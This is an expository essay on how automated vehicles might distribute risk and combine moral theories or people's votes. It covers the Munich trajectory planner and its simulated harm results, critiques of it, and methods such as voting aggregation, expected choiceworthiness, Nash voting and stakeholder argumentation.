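The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that mundane situations deserve more attention than crashes. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, take up two of his examples, a crosswalk with limited visibility and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Slowing down at the crosswalk protects pedestrians but delays everyone behind the vehicle.

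Researchers at the Technical University of Munich reached a similar view in 2021. They wanted research to cover all situations on public roads, not only moral dilemmas, according to *New article autonomous driving ethics from trolley problem to ethics of risk*, a notice from the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). On this approach, the vehicle constantly divides risk among people, and a dilemma is an extreme case of that task. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, adds that a system built to minimise crashes could still shift danger from car passengers to pedestrians and cyclists, which crash totals alone would not reveal.

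Geoff Keeling's 2020 article *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* defends the use of dilemma cases. Suryana and colleagues wrongly list him among the critics of such cases. Critics say that the crashes they describe will hardly ever happen and that real choices involve uncertainty. Keeling replies that neither point makes the cases irrelevant. A simplified case can isolate one moral consideration, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause, and designers need to know which considerations matter before they can combine them with probabilities.

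The Munich work itself supports him on this. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) invents choices between two options for two people, with exact probabilities and harms, to show what is wrong with relying on a single principle. These dilemma cases with added risk can help test a rule for everyday driving, but they cannot show how often the rule will matter or whom it will affect most over a million trips.

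### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that divides risk in all driving, and Geisslinger's thesis develops it further. Ten times a second, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different speeds. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.
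2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

Risk here means expected harm, so the planner needs a probability and a harm score for each possible collision. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will be and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner then calculates how much the range of likely positions overlaps with the vehicle's planned position.

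Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm with a curve fitted to American crash records. It gives the probability of a MAIS3+ injury based on the change in a person's velocity, the part of the vehicle that is hit, and whether a vehicle protects the person. The planner calculates the change in velocity from the masses and velocities of the two colliding parties, much as in Ethical Valence Theory.

When a car hits a cyclist, her velocity changes by nearly the full relative speed and she has no bodywork to protect her, so the model gives her a much higher harm score than the driver. Scores always lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the extreme values that the vulnerability constant in Ethical Valence Theory can take. The model deliberately leaves out age and gender. It also leaves out how many people are in a car and where they sit, because this information is usually unavailable to the vehicle.

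#### Four principles in one cost

The planner combines four principles in a single figure:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk between pairs of road users + w₃ × largest possible harm − responsibility discount

The first term represents total risk, the utilitarian concern. The second represents equality. The third represents concern for the worst off and does not depend on probability, so a remote chance of a fatal crash counts as much as a likely one. Geisslinger and colleagues raise the largest harm to a power of at least 1 to scale this term down.

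The discount gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. The planner calculates the area that each road user can reach without breaking traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, perhaps because she would have to run a red light to get there, the planner assigns her partial responsibility. With a responsibility value of 0.3, only 70% of her risk counts towards the average. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small responsibility value because their vehicles create more danger on the road. Geisslinger warns that too large a discount would make the vehicle deliberately endanger people who break rules. He therefore ties the discount to the first term and keeps every responsibility value below 1.

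#### The cap on acceptable risk

For valid paths, the planner adds penalties for slow progress and discomfort to the penalty for risk. If no path is valid, it drops the first two and considers only risk. It therefore still has a trigger, the lack of a valid path, but this differs from the 2020 trigger. The planner divides risk by the same principles before and after the trigger.

Geisslinger demonstrates the cap with a vehicle behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, the vehicle overtakes because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the risk. With a cap of one in ten million, it stays behind, although nobody wrote a rule about overtaking scooters. This works only if the vehicle plans far enough ahead. When it planned one second ahead instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking and risked starting a manoeuvre it should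 have avoided.

A stricter cap does not always make traffic safer. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, the total harm from crashes fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with a cap of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a cap of one in a million. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other traffic never reacts, so a vehicle that slows down or stops may be hit from behind. Real drivers usually brake, but a vehicle that hesitates too much could still cause some rear-end crashes.

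### Who was hurt in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger also used the 2,000 scenarios to compare different ways of dividing risk. He ran each principle separately, then a combined planner with weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst off. For comparison, he added a selfish planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and an ordinary planner that did not consider risk. The figures add up the harm scores from every simulated crash, without the cap:

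| Planner | Automated vehicle | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ordinary | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The thesis counts pedestrians and cyclists within a larger group of everyone outside the vehicle, so the table separates them by subtraction. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cuts harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated vehicle, and harm to the vehicle does rise by 0.51. But harm to other road users, mostly people in cars and trucks, rises by 1.07, so most of the extra harm falls on people who had no say in the vehicle's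 settings.

Most of the reduction in total harm comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner produces 46% less harm than the ordinary one, and it more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Avoiding a collision to protect the vehicle also protects the other party.

The combined planner performs almost the same as the one that minimises total risk, though it does slightly better for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly worse for everyone else. A planner guided only by concern for the worst off causes almost as much harm as one that ignores risk, probably because it disregards probability and so accepts likely crashes to avoid unlikely disasters.

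These results are weak evidence about real roads. Many of the scenarios were designed to be dangerous, and the automated vehicle could hit walls and barriers, which the other traffic could not. The totals come from few crashes, so a few different outcomes could change the smaller differences. In the 2022 article, which gave all the principles equal weight, the combined and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the vehicle. Neither study tested the responsibility discount, because the simulated road users never react and so cannot take responsibility for avoiding a crash.

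Geisslinger found that the selfish and combined planners often chose paths so similar that the difference was hard to see in any one scenario. An inspector who rode for a day in a vehicle using each planner might not notice a difference, so a regulator would need data from a fleet to find out which road users a planner favours.

### Can rival theories share a formula?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the Munich planner mixes principles from rival theories without justifying the mixture. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the objection, the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles may directly oppose each other.

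Medical ethics has had a similar dispute, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress recommend deciding each case by balancing several principles, such as respect for patients' choices and the duty to do no harm. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser reply that a list of principles gives no guidance when the principles conflict, unless some theory connects them.

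The Munich researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply. Geisslinger's thesis, which he submitted in October 2023, comes closest. He writes that philosophers want their theories to be consistent, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. He also accepts that the principles conflict and treats this as a reason to combine them. Three of his invented cases each show one principle choosing an option that he expects many people to reject:

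| Principle that chooses A | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Least harm to the worst off | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

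The other two principles favour B in every case. With either the thesis's weights or equal weights, the combined formula chooses B in the first two cases but A in the third. Option A is not absurd in the third case, since it rules out the worst injuries, but the formula has not corrected the principle it was supposed to correct.

#### What the weights can and cannot fix

Some weights also defeat the formula's purpose by bringing back the levelling-down problem. Suppose one road user has a risk of 0.3 and another a risk of 0.1, and a second path would raise the lower risk to 0.2 without helping anyone or changing the largest harm. The second path raises the average risk from 0.20 to 0.25 but reduces the difference between the two risks from 0.20 to 0.10. With equal weights, as in the 2022 simulations, the combined cost falls from 0.40 to 0.35 (leaving out the unchanged term for the worst off),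 so the vehicle chooses the second path.

The weights in the thesis avoid this problem because the weight for equality is less than half the weight for total risk, but the responsibility discount can bring it back. If the safer person has broken a rule and has a responsibility value of 0.8, the cost falls from 0.109 to 0.102 when her risk doubles. The vehicle would then endanger her for nobody's benefit, which Geisslinger wanted to rule out. With his weights, capping responsibility values at about 0.5 would prevent this.

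Even with sensible weights, the combined formula has another flaw, which is that people who are in no danger can change its choice. For example, one path might give a pedestrian a 10% chance of a harm of 0.9, and another a 90% chance of a harm of 0.7, while one other road user is safe either way. The formula chooses the first path, as most people would. If the vehicle also detects eight people who are in no danger, the pedestrian's risk counts for much less, because the formula averages risk over everyone detected. The term for the largest harm stays the same, so with the power in that term set to 1, the vehicle switches to the path that will probably injure her. A designer could fix this by counting only the people whose risk depends on the choice.

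Adjustable weights therefore answer part of the objection. They ensure that the vehicle always reaches a decision, and careful limits on them can exclude some perverse results. But they do not explain why total risk should count four times as much as equality. A value pluralist would accept principles from different sources but would still want a reason for adding them up and for choosing these weights.

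#### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger looks for that reason in public opinion. He asked website visitors nine questions about dividing risk between two people and worked out which weights best fitted each person's answers. The weights in his simulation are the averages for 247 people, mostly men and mostly German. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This suggests that a mix of the principles fairly describes how many people judge such cases.

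The weights that individuals gave to the worst off were spread over about 85 percentage points, so the average may not be a view that many people hold, and it may not be right. Geisslinger acknowledges that a mean is a compromise, not a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept.

He also appeals to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules they will live under without knowing what their own position will be. The participants, however, judged the cases as outside observers who risked nothing, and such observers might accept a gamble with strangers' lives that they would refuse for themselves. This may be the kind of borrowing out of context that Kirchmair and Paulo had in mind.

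In a later book, published in 2025 and reviewed by Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair themselves call for "sensible ways of accounting for both public morality and traditional moral theory". Their objection to the Munich planner is therefore probably that its way of combining sources lacks sufficient justification, not that it draws on several.

### Risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticise the Munich planner for calculating everyone's risk from what the automated vehicle knows, although other road users may know much less. When the automated vehicle overtakes a slower car through that car's blind spot, it can see the car clearly and predict its path well, but the car's driver may not know the vehicle is there. The planner could therefore rate cutting in front as safe even though it could alarm the driver.

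The planner's harm model accounts for mass and protection, so their further claim that it ignores differences in severity is not quite right. Their point about knowledge is stronger, and Geisslinger concedes that his vehicle detects only part of what other road users see.

Tolksdorf and colleagues gave their vehicle three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk the vehicle estimates for itself. The altruistic setting minimises risk from the other road users' perspective, including their uncertainty about what the vehicle will do. The collective setting minimises the average of these two risks. They ran each of the 683 scenarios seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, for low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other drivers.

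The settings produced recognisably different driving. At a T-junction, the egoistic vehicle turned left before an approaching car arrived, while the other two let the car pass first. At a merge, the collective vehicle entered a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. Considering other people did not always slow the vehicle down, since the collective vehicle travelled slightly further than the egoistic one in the merging scenarios when uncertainty was low.

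The collective setting slightly raises the vehicle's own risk and cuts the risk to each other road user, as that person would estimate it, by up to 22.3%. These estimates partly reflect how predictable the vehicle is to others, so the cut is not equivalent to a 22% fall in injuries. A driver who cannot predict what the vehicle will do has a legitimate complaint even if no crash follows. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. A vehicle on the road would have to estimate those levels.

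#### Why pure altruism did worst

The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk. It gives no weight to the vehicle's own risk, so it accepts any increase in that risk to reduce someone else's even slightly. If one path has a risk of 2 each for the vehicle and the other car, and a second path has a risk of 10 for the vehicle and 1.9 for the other car, the altruistic vehicle takes the second, and the total risk is 11.9 instead of 4.

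The sacrifice also achieved little. The collective setting had already removed much of the danger to others, because avoiding a collision protects both parties. The altruistic vehicle did not consistently reduce others' risk much further. At the T-junction it even came closer to other vehicles on average than the egoistic one did, possibly because it waited where the unresponsive traffic then drove past it.

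This result partly follows from how Tolksdorf and colleagues measured success. Their overall figure counts the vehicle's risk and other people's risk equally, so a setting that ignores either one is likely to score badly. But equal counting is reasonable, because the vehicle's risk falls on its passengers. An altruistic setting puts them at greater risk to protect others, and they may include a child who had no say in the choice.

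### Passing a cyclist across a solid line

Some everyday choices involve values that the risk formulas leave out. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about a commuter on the way to an important meeting. Her vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The vehicle may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe place to pass is in sight. She would arrive on time if it could keep its current speed.

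The experts' reasons fell into 13 categories, and safety consistently came first. The experts were more flexible about traffic law, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance according to the circumstances. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a vehicle should be able to depart from a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine important values. They also use such reasons to test whether a vehicle's behaviour is acceptable. The sample was 18 specialists, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot be taken to represent the public or cyclists. But their answers show that people who know the technology well would not simply program a vehicle to obey every road marking.

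Ethical Valence Theory could represent the case with penalties for crossing the line and for getting close to the cyclist, and a reward for progress. The result would depend on how many points the meeting is worth, which no valence survey has measured. Following the cyclist closely for several minutes would also put pressure on her, so waiting does not necessarily respect her claim.

The Munich planner would have more trouble. If the vehicle travels at 10 m/s and the cyclist at 5 m/s, getting from 10 metres behind her to 10 metres ahead takes at least four seconds. The planner looks only two seconds ahead, so it would start to overtake having examined at most half of the manoeuvre. It also estimates collision risk only for road users it has detected, so a car hidden beyond the next bend would not raise its estimate of the risk of overtaking.

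Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough to pass safely. Such a line gives information about danger that the vehicle's sensors lack, and software that crosses it because the lane looks empty ignores that information. A manufacturer that permits crossing the line to pass cyclists takes this risk far more often than one impatient driver who crosses once, because any vehicle it sells may cross whenever it catches up with a cyclist on such a road.

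## Combining moral theories or people's votes in one decision

Under Ethical Valence Theory, a vehicle resolves every conflict using one moral profile that somebody has selected. People who prefer a different profile may influence the valences but not the rule. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want vehicles to put passengers first, and 40% want them to put children on foot first. If the city selects a profile that always favours passengers, the 40% lose even when a passenger risks only a broken arm and a child risks death. A method that considers both positions in each decision could protect the passengers in most conflicts and the child in this one.

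Most of these methods combine either many people's votes or the verdicts of several moral theories, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true.

### A vote among 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that software can make ethical decisions without agreed principles by combining people's opinions. Their vehicle would use the vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law gave no answer. The method has four steps:

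1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1,303,778 people had made 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each.
2. For each voter, the software learns a model of her preferences. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as how many children die and whether the victims are passengers, and gives each feature a weight.
3. The software merges the models into a single summary model by averaging the weights.
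4. In an emergency, the vehicle scores every available outcome with the averaged weights and selects the one with the highest score.

As in the choice model of Gros and colleagues, an outcome's lead in score determines the probability that the voter will choose it, here 84% for a lead of 1 point and 98% for a lead of 2. The 1.3 million models are averaged in advance because a vehicle with a split second to act cannot evaluate them all.

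Different voting rules often produce different winners from the same votes. Plurality counts first choices, the Borda count awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, and Copeland's rule counts head-to-head victories. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome that their summary model scores highest wins or ties for first under all three. The same holds for any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. The vehicle can therefore choose the highest-scoring outcome without running an election.

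The proof relies on a property called swap-dominance. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if every ranking with A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. A voting rule is "efficient" if, whenever A swap-dominates B, it never selects B without also selecting A. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and Copeland's rule are stable with this model, meaning that the winner still wins if some of the other outcomes become unavailable.

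These guarantees apply to the summary model, which treats each voter's preferences as those of one average person plus random variation. Real voters differ more than that, and different voting rules could produce different outcomes for them. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest dividing voters among a small number of models instead, but acknowledge that their results would then no longer apply.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on 3,000 cases. The summary model selected the same winner as a Borda count among the individual voter models in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information about the voter models, but it doesn't show how well those models match the voters. In a simulation with invented voters, whose true preferences were known, the models found the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons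 per voter and 92.4% after 100. Each real voter gave only 14 answers, and each model has 23 weights, so many different sets of weights can fit a voter's answers perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few, and cite later work that improves the models by assuming that voters resemble one another.

#### What averaging does to minorities

Suppose 60% of voters mildly prefer outcome A, scoring it 1 point above B, and 40% strongly prefer B, scoring it 2 points above A. If every voter model cast a ballot, A would win with about 51%. But the average difference between A's score and B's is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the summary model selects B. Some people would welcome a method that considers strength of feeling, but the model infers strength from how consistently people answer. Someone who always saves the younger group may just be following a simple rule to finish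 the survey quickly.

Averaging can also hide a conflict. If half the voters give youth a weight of +2 and half give it −2, the average is 0, and the vehicle ignores age even though every voter cared about it.

A rule that averages people's votes may look like a reasonable compromise for one crash but give the minority nothing across a whole fleet. If 70% of voters give youth a weight of 1 and 30% give it 0 because they think age should not count, the average is 0.7, and the vehicle spares the younger person whenever two outcomes differ only in age. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) describes designers as facing a "compound decision problem", because they settle how many vehicles will handle hundreds or thousands of similar situations.

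Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, use a latent class choice model, which sorts people into a few groups with different moral preferences and estimates each group's size. The model keeps opposing views visible, but the designer still needs a rule for combining the groups.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are to be true

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can assign each theory a credence, which is her degree of belief in it on a scale from 0 to 1. Each theory also gives every action a score for how strongly it supports that action, which philosophers call choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that when these scores are comparable across theories, she should choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

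expected choiceworthiness of an action = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the action under that theory)

MacAskill and colleagues object to the alternative of following whichever theory seems most likely, because the result then depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, she would follow the rival instead, even though the two versions agree about the case in front of her. Splitting a theory in this way doesn't change expected choiceworthiness.

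Following the favourite theory also ignores the stakes. Suppose a designer is 51% confident in a theory on which swerving is slightly better than braking, and 49% confident in one on which swerving is gravely wrong. Braking is morally safer, even though she thinks it is probably slightly worse.

The argument for this formula is that people already treat uncertainty about facts this way. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is unsure whether it is morally permissible to eat chicken. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which abilities matter morally. It would be strange if she had to find out which it was before she could decide what to eat.

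Kyle Bogosian's 2017 article was the first to discuss moral uncertainty in intelligent machines, as Ecoffet and Lehman note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), but it contained no algorithms or experiments. Also in 2017, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied the idea to automated vehicles, whose programmers may be unsure which moral theory should govern a crash.

#### When changing the units changes the victim

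The formula works only if both theories use the same units, and nobody knows how to convert utilitarian units into duty-based ones. The scores below for the simulated street show what can go wrong. The utilitarian scores are rounded sums of the harm to each person at the faster speed. The duty-based scores are invented for a theory that objects mainly to hitting people outside the vehicle. The designer has 60% credence in the utilitarian theory and 40% in the duty-based one.

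| BMW hits | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness | With duty-based scores × 10 | After variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën | −53 | −6 | −34.2 | −55.8 | −0.78 |
| Child | −23 | −10 | −17.8 | −53.8 | 0.30 |
| Wall | −39 | 0 | −23.4 | −23.4 | 0.49 |

With the original scores, the BMW runs over the child. Multiplying the duty-based scores by 10, or by any number above 2.4, makes it hit the wall instead. Yet the multiplication does not change the duty-based theory, just as measuring a road in metres instead of kilometres does not make it longer.

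Variance normalisation removes the units from each theory's scores. The software subtracts the theory's average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The standard deviation is 12.3 for the utilitarian scores and 4.1 for the duty-based ones. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies their standard deviation by 10, so the normalised scores stay the same. With or without that multiplication, the BMW hits the wall unless the designer's credence in the utilitarian theory is above about 65%.

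But the spread depends on which actions are available. Suppose the BMW could also mount the pavement and hit a bystander, with a utilitarian score of −60 and a duty-based score of −40. This option increases the spread of the duty-based scores much more than the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the duty-based objection to hitting the child is smaller after normalisation. The normalised totals become 0.98 for the child and 0.56 for the wall. The BMW now hits the child because of an added option that both theories rank last.

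Designers could avoid this by calculating the spread once, from a fixed library of traffic situations, and using it in every decision. The rule would then be an ordinary weighted sum, and adding an option could not change the ranking of the others. The weights would still depend on which situations someone chose for the library, since one full of crashes would give different weights from one full of overtaking manoeuvres.

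#### A theory with 1% credence

A decision rule is fanatical if a very unlikely theory can determine the result because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Suppose the designer has 1% credence in a theory that gives every illegal manoeuvre a score of −1,000,000. This lowers the expected choiceworthiness of each illegal manoeuvre by 10,000, while the utilitarian scores on the street differ by 30 at most. The vehicle would never break a traffic law to save a life, although the designer is 99% sure that it sometimes should.

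Normalising within each decision seems to prevent this. With three options, a theory's normalised scores can differ by at most about 2.4, so a theory with 1% credence can shift the result by only about 0.02. However, Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that normalisation does not solve the problem of fanaticism.

A fixed library can bring the problem back. Suppose a theory scores all options equally in 9,999 of the library's 10,000 situations and differently only in the remaining one. Because its average spread is tiny, its normalised scores in that one situation are about 100 times larger than usual. With 1% credence, it then has about as much influence there as a theory with nearly full credence and ordinary stakes. Capping the differences between normalised scores would prevent this, but it would also reduce the influence of a theory that was right about a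 rare catastrophe.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids exchange rates between theories. It extends the Markov decision process, the planning method that de Moura and colleagues use, to several moral theories. Stakeholders rank the theories and can place some on the same level if they are unsure. A theory on a lower level affects the decision only when those above it do not settle the choice. This prevents an unlikely theory at the bottom from dominating the decision, but it also means that a trivial advantage under the top theory outweighs a disaster under the next.

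### Parliaments and voting budgets

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides. The delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. This gives a majority a reason to bargain with smaller groups instead of ignoring them.

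In an imagined parliament of moral theories deciding how a vehicle should drive, utilitarian delegates might care most about the gap it leaves beside cyclists, because that affects every trip. Duty-based delegates might care most that it never mounts the pavement. The two groups could trade support so that each gets what it values most. However, two engineers who imagined the same parliament could arrive at different bargains, and nobody could check which was right.

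Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting implements a similar idea in software. Each theory has its own learning program, and every program receives the same budget of votes. At each step, the programs spend votes for or against the available actions, the software multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory, and the action with the highest total wins. The programs learn by trial and error how to spend their budgets to their own theory's advantage.

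Ecoffet and Lehman compared this with variance voting, which normalises each theory's scores and prevents tactical voting. They ran the tests in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The utilitarian theory counted all harm, while the duty-based theory counted only harm that the software caused.

In the simplest version, the software could divert the trolley towards one bystander. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the main track, because each theory's program spent its whole budget on its preferred action. When the software faced two such decisions in a row, with the stakes of the second unknown in advance, the programs saved some votes and the number of people began to affect the result. With variance voting, the number of people affected the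 result in both versions.

Another world offered a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits X people | −X | 0 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but this option avoids the worst result under either theory. Nash voting almost never selected it unless the programs had trained without information about which theory they would face. Variance voting selected it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. If X is 10 and the table describes a single decision, the variance formula selects it at any utilitarian credence between about 23% and 88%.

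Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people. Neither theory would choose this action, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, for the same reason that the pavement changed the BMW's choice. It did not affect Nash voting.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter dictates the result. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore expect every method to have some flaw of this kind. A scale fixed in advance avoids the theorem by specifying how much a point under one theory is worth under another, which is information the votes do not contain.

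### Credence is not a head count

A credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, whereas a population share measures how many people accept it. The two are easy to confuse because both lie between 0 and 1 and fit the same formulas. Ecoffet and Lehman let designers set credences from their own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. Martinho and colleagues use the moral differences between groups in society to represent an AI system's moral uncertainty.

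A designer's credence in a moral view need not equal the share of people who hold it, though popularity may be some evidence of truth. Suppose 80% of residents think that vehicles should favour the young. A designer who reads a strong argument against this view may lower her credence in it to 30%, but the share stays at 80% until other people change their minds. A larger survey could measure the share more precisely, but it would not make the view more likely to be true.

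The two methods also serve different purposes. Counting people's votes gives those exposed to a risk a fair say in how vehicles distribute it, while weighing credences helps a designer avoid doing something gravely wrong. If 5% of residents believe that a manoeuvre is gravely wrong, a democrat may let the majority decide, but a designer with 5% credence in that belief might avoid the manoeuvre because the possible wrong is so serious.

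Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use credences in moral theories as a proxy for the shares of people who hold them, then adjust the credences to the situation. In their main example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a patient or a stock of insulin that many others may need. The robot has little time to predict how badly those others will need the insulin, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of utilitarian reasoning for the insulin but not for the patient. With initial credences of 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for duty-based ethics, their multiplying rule cuts the utilitarian weight for the insulin to 13%.

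This adjustment no longer fits a head count, since the robot's lack of time does not change how many people are utilitarians. It also fits credence poorly, because the uncertainty is in the robot's predictions, not in the moral theory. A planner could represent that uncertainty directly by assigning a probability to each of several possible futures.

Using different weights for different actions also has a strange result, which Szabo and Modgil prove can happen under a broad class of rules. In one of their examples, both theories favour the insulin, but the method saves the patient:

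| Theory | Weight for the insulin | Score for the insulin | Weight for the patient | Score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women can have a higher admission rate than men in every university department and still have a lower rate overall, if more of them apply to selective departments. On this view, the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

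The comparison fails because an admission rate has a true zero and a moral score may not. Subtracting 3 from both two-level scores doesn't change the strength of that theory's preference, but the totals become 1.0 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, and the method's choice now matches that of both theories. The robot's original choice therefore depended on an arbitrary zero point.

### Letting stakeholders argue

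Votes and weighted sums reduce a moral position to numbers and leave out the reasons for it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) instead models each stakeholder as a source of arguments, which can attack one another. The software looks for sets whose arguments do not attack one another and together counter every attack from outside the set.

In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The parents' rules support telling only the parents, the law supports calling the police, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires otherwise. The teenager could argue that the marijuana is medicine, but an observation that it is not defeats this argument completely.

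Two sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against. The software compares the values behind them using a ranking that puts legality first and health last. Liao and colleagues' democratic principle ranks one set at least as high as another if, for every value in the second set, the first has one at least as important. The set for calling the police wins because it contains legality. Under their elitist principle, which here means comparing the least important value in each set, the sets tie because both contain health.

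The outcome under the democratic principle depends on how the stakeholders' values are ranked, not on how many stakeholders take each side. The family and the manufacturer both oppose calling the police, and ten more stakeholders on their side would change the outcome only if they brought in a value ranked as high as legality. Whoever ranks the values therefore has most of the power over the decision. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and leave the number and importance of stakeholders for future work.

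*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy, a system that handles moral dilemmas in three stages. The software first checks whether the arguments already settle the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' rules and checks whether their joint expertise settles it. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the given context.

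This approach could suit the case of the commuter stuck behind a cyclist at a solid line. Her argument for crossing depends on the opposite lane being clear, so a bend that hides oncoming traffic would defeat it, however important her meeting was. In a weighted sum, an important enough meeting could outweigh the risk from the bend. The vehicle also has several seconds to consider this decision, which it would not have just before a crash.

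### Fanaticism, gaming, explanation and consistency

The methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | Can an unlikely theory or a small group dominate? | How could someone game it? | Does the same situation always get the same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged votes | Yes, with large enough weights | Give more extreme answers than one believes | Yes |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | Yes | Inflate a theory's scores | Yes |
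| The same, normalised in each decision | Hardly, with few options | Add or remove options | Yes, but an irrelevant option can change it |
| The same, normalised over a fixed library | Yes, in situations that are rare in the library | Choose a favourable library | Yes |
| Moral parliament | Unlikely, but it may win concessions | Bluff while bargaining | Not necessarily |
| Nash voting | Not in a single decision | Make rivals spend their votes early | Not if budgets carry over |
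| Stakeholder arguments | Yes, if it has the top-ranked value | Attach that value to one's own rule | Yes, if the rules and ranking stay fixed |

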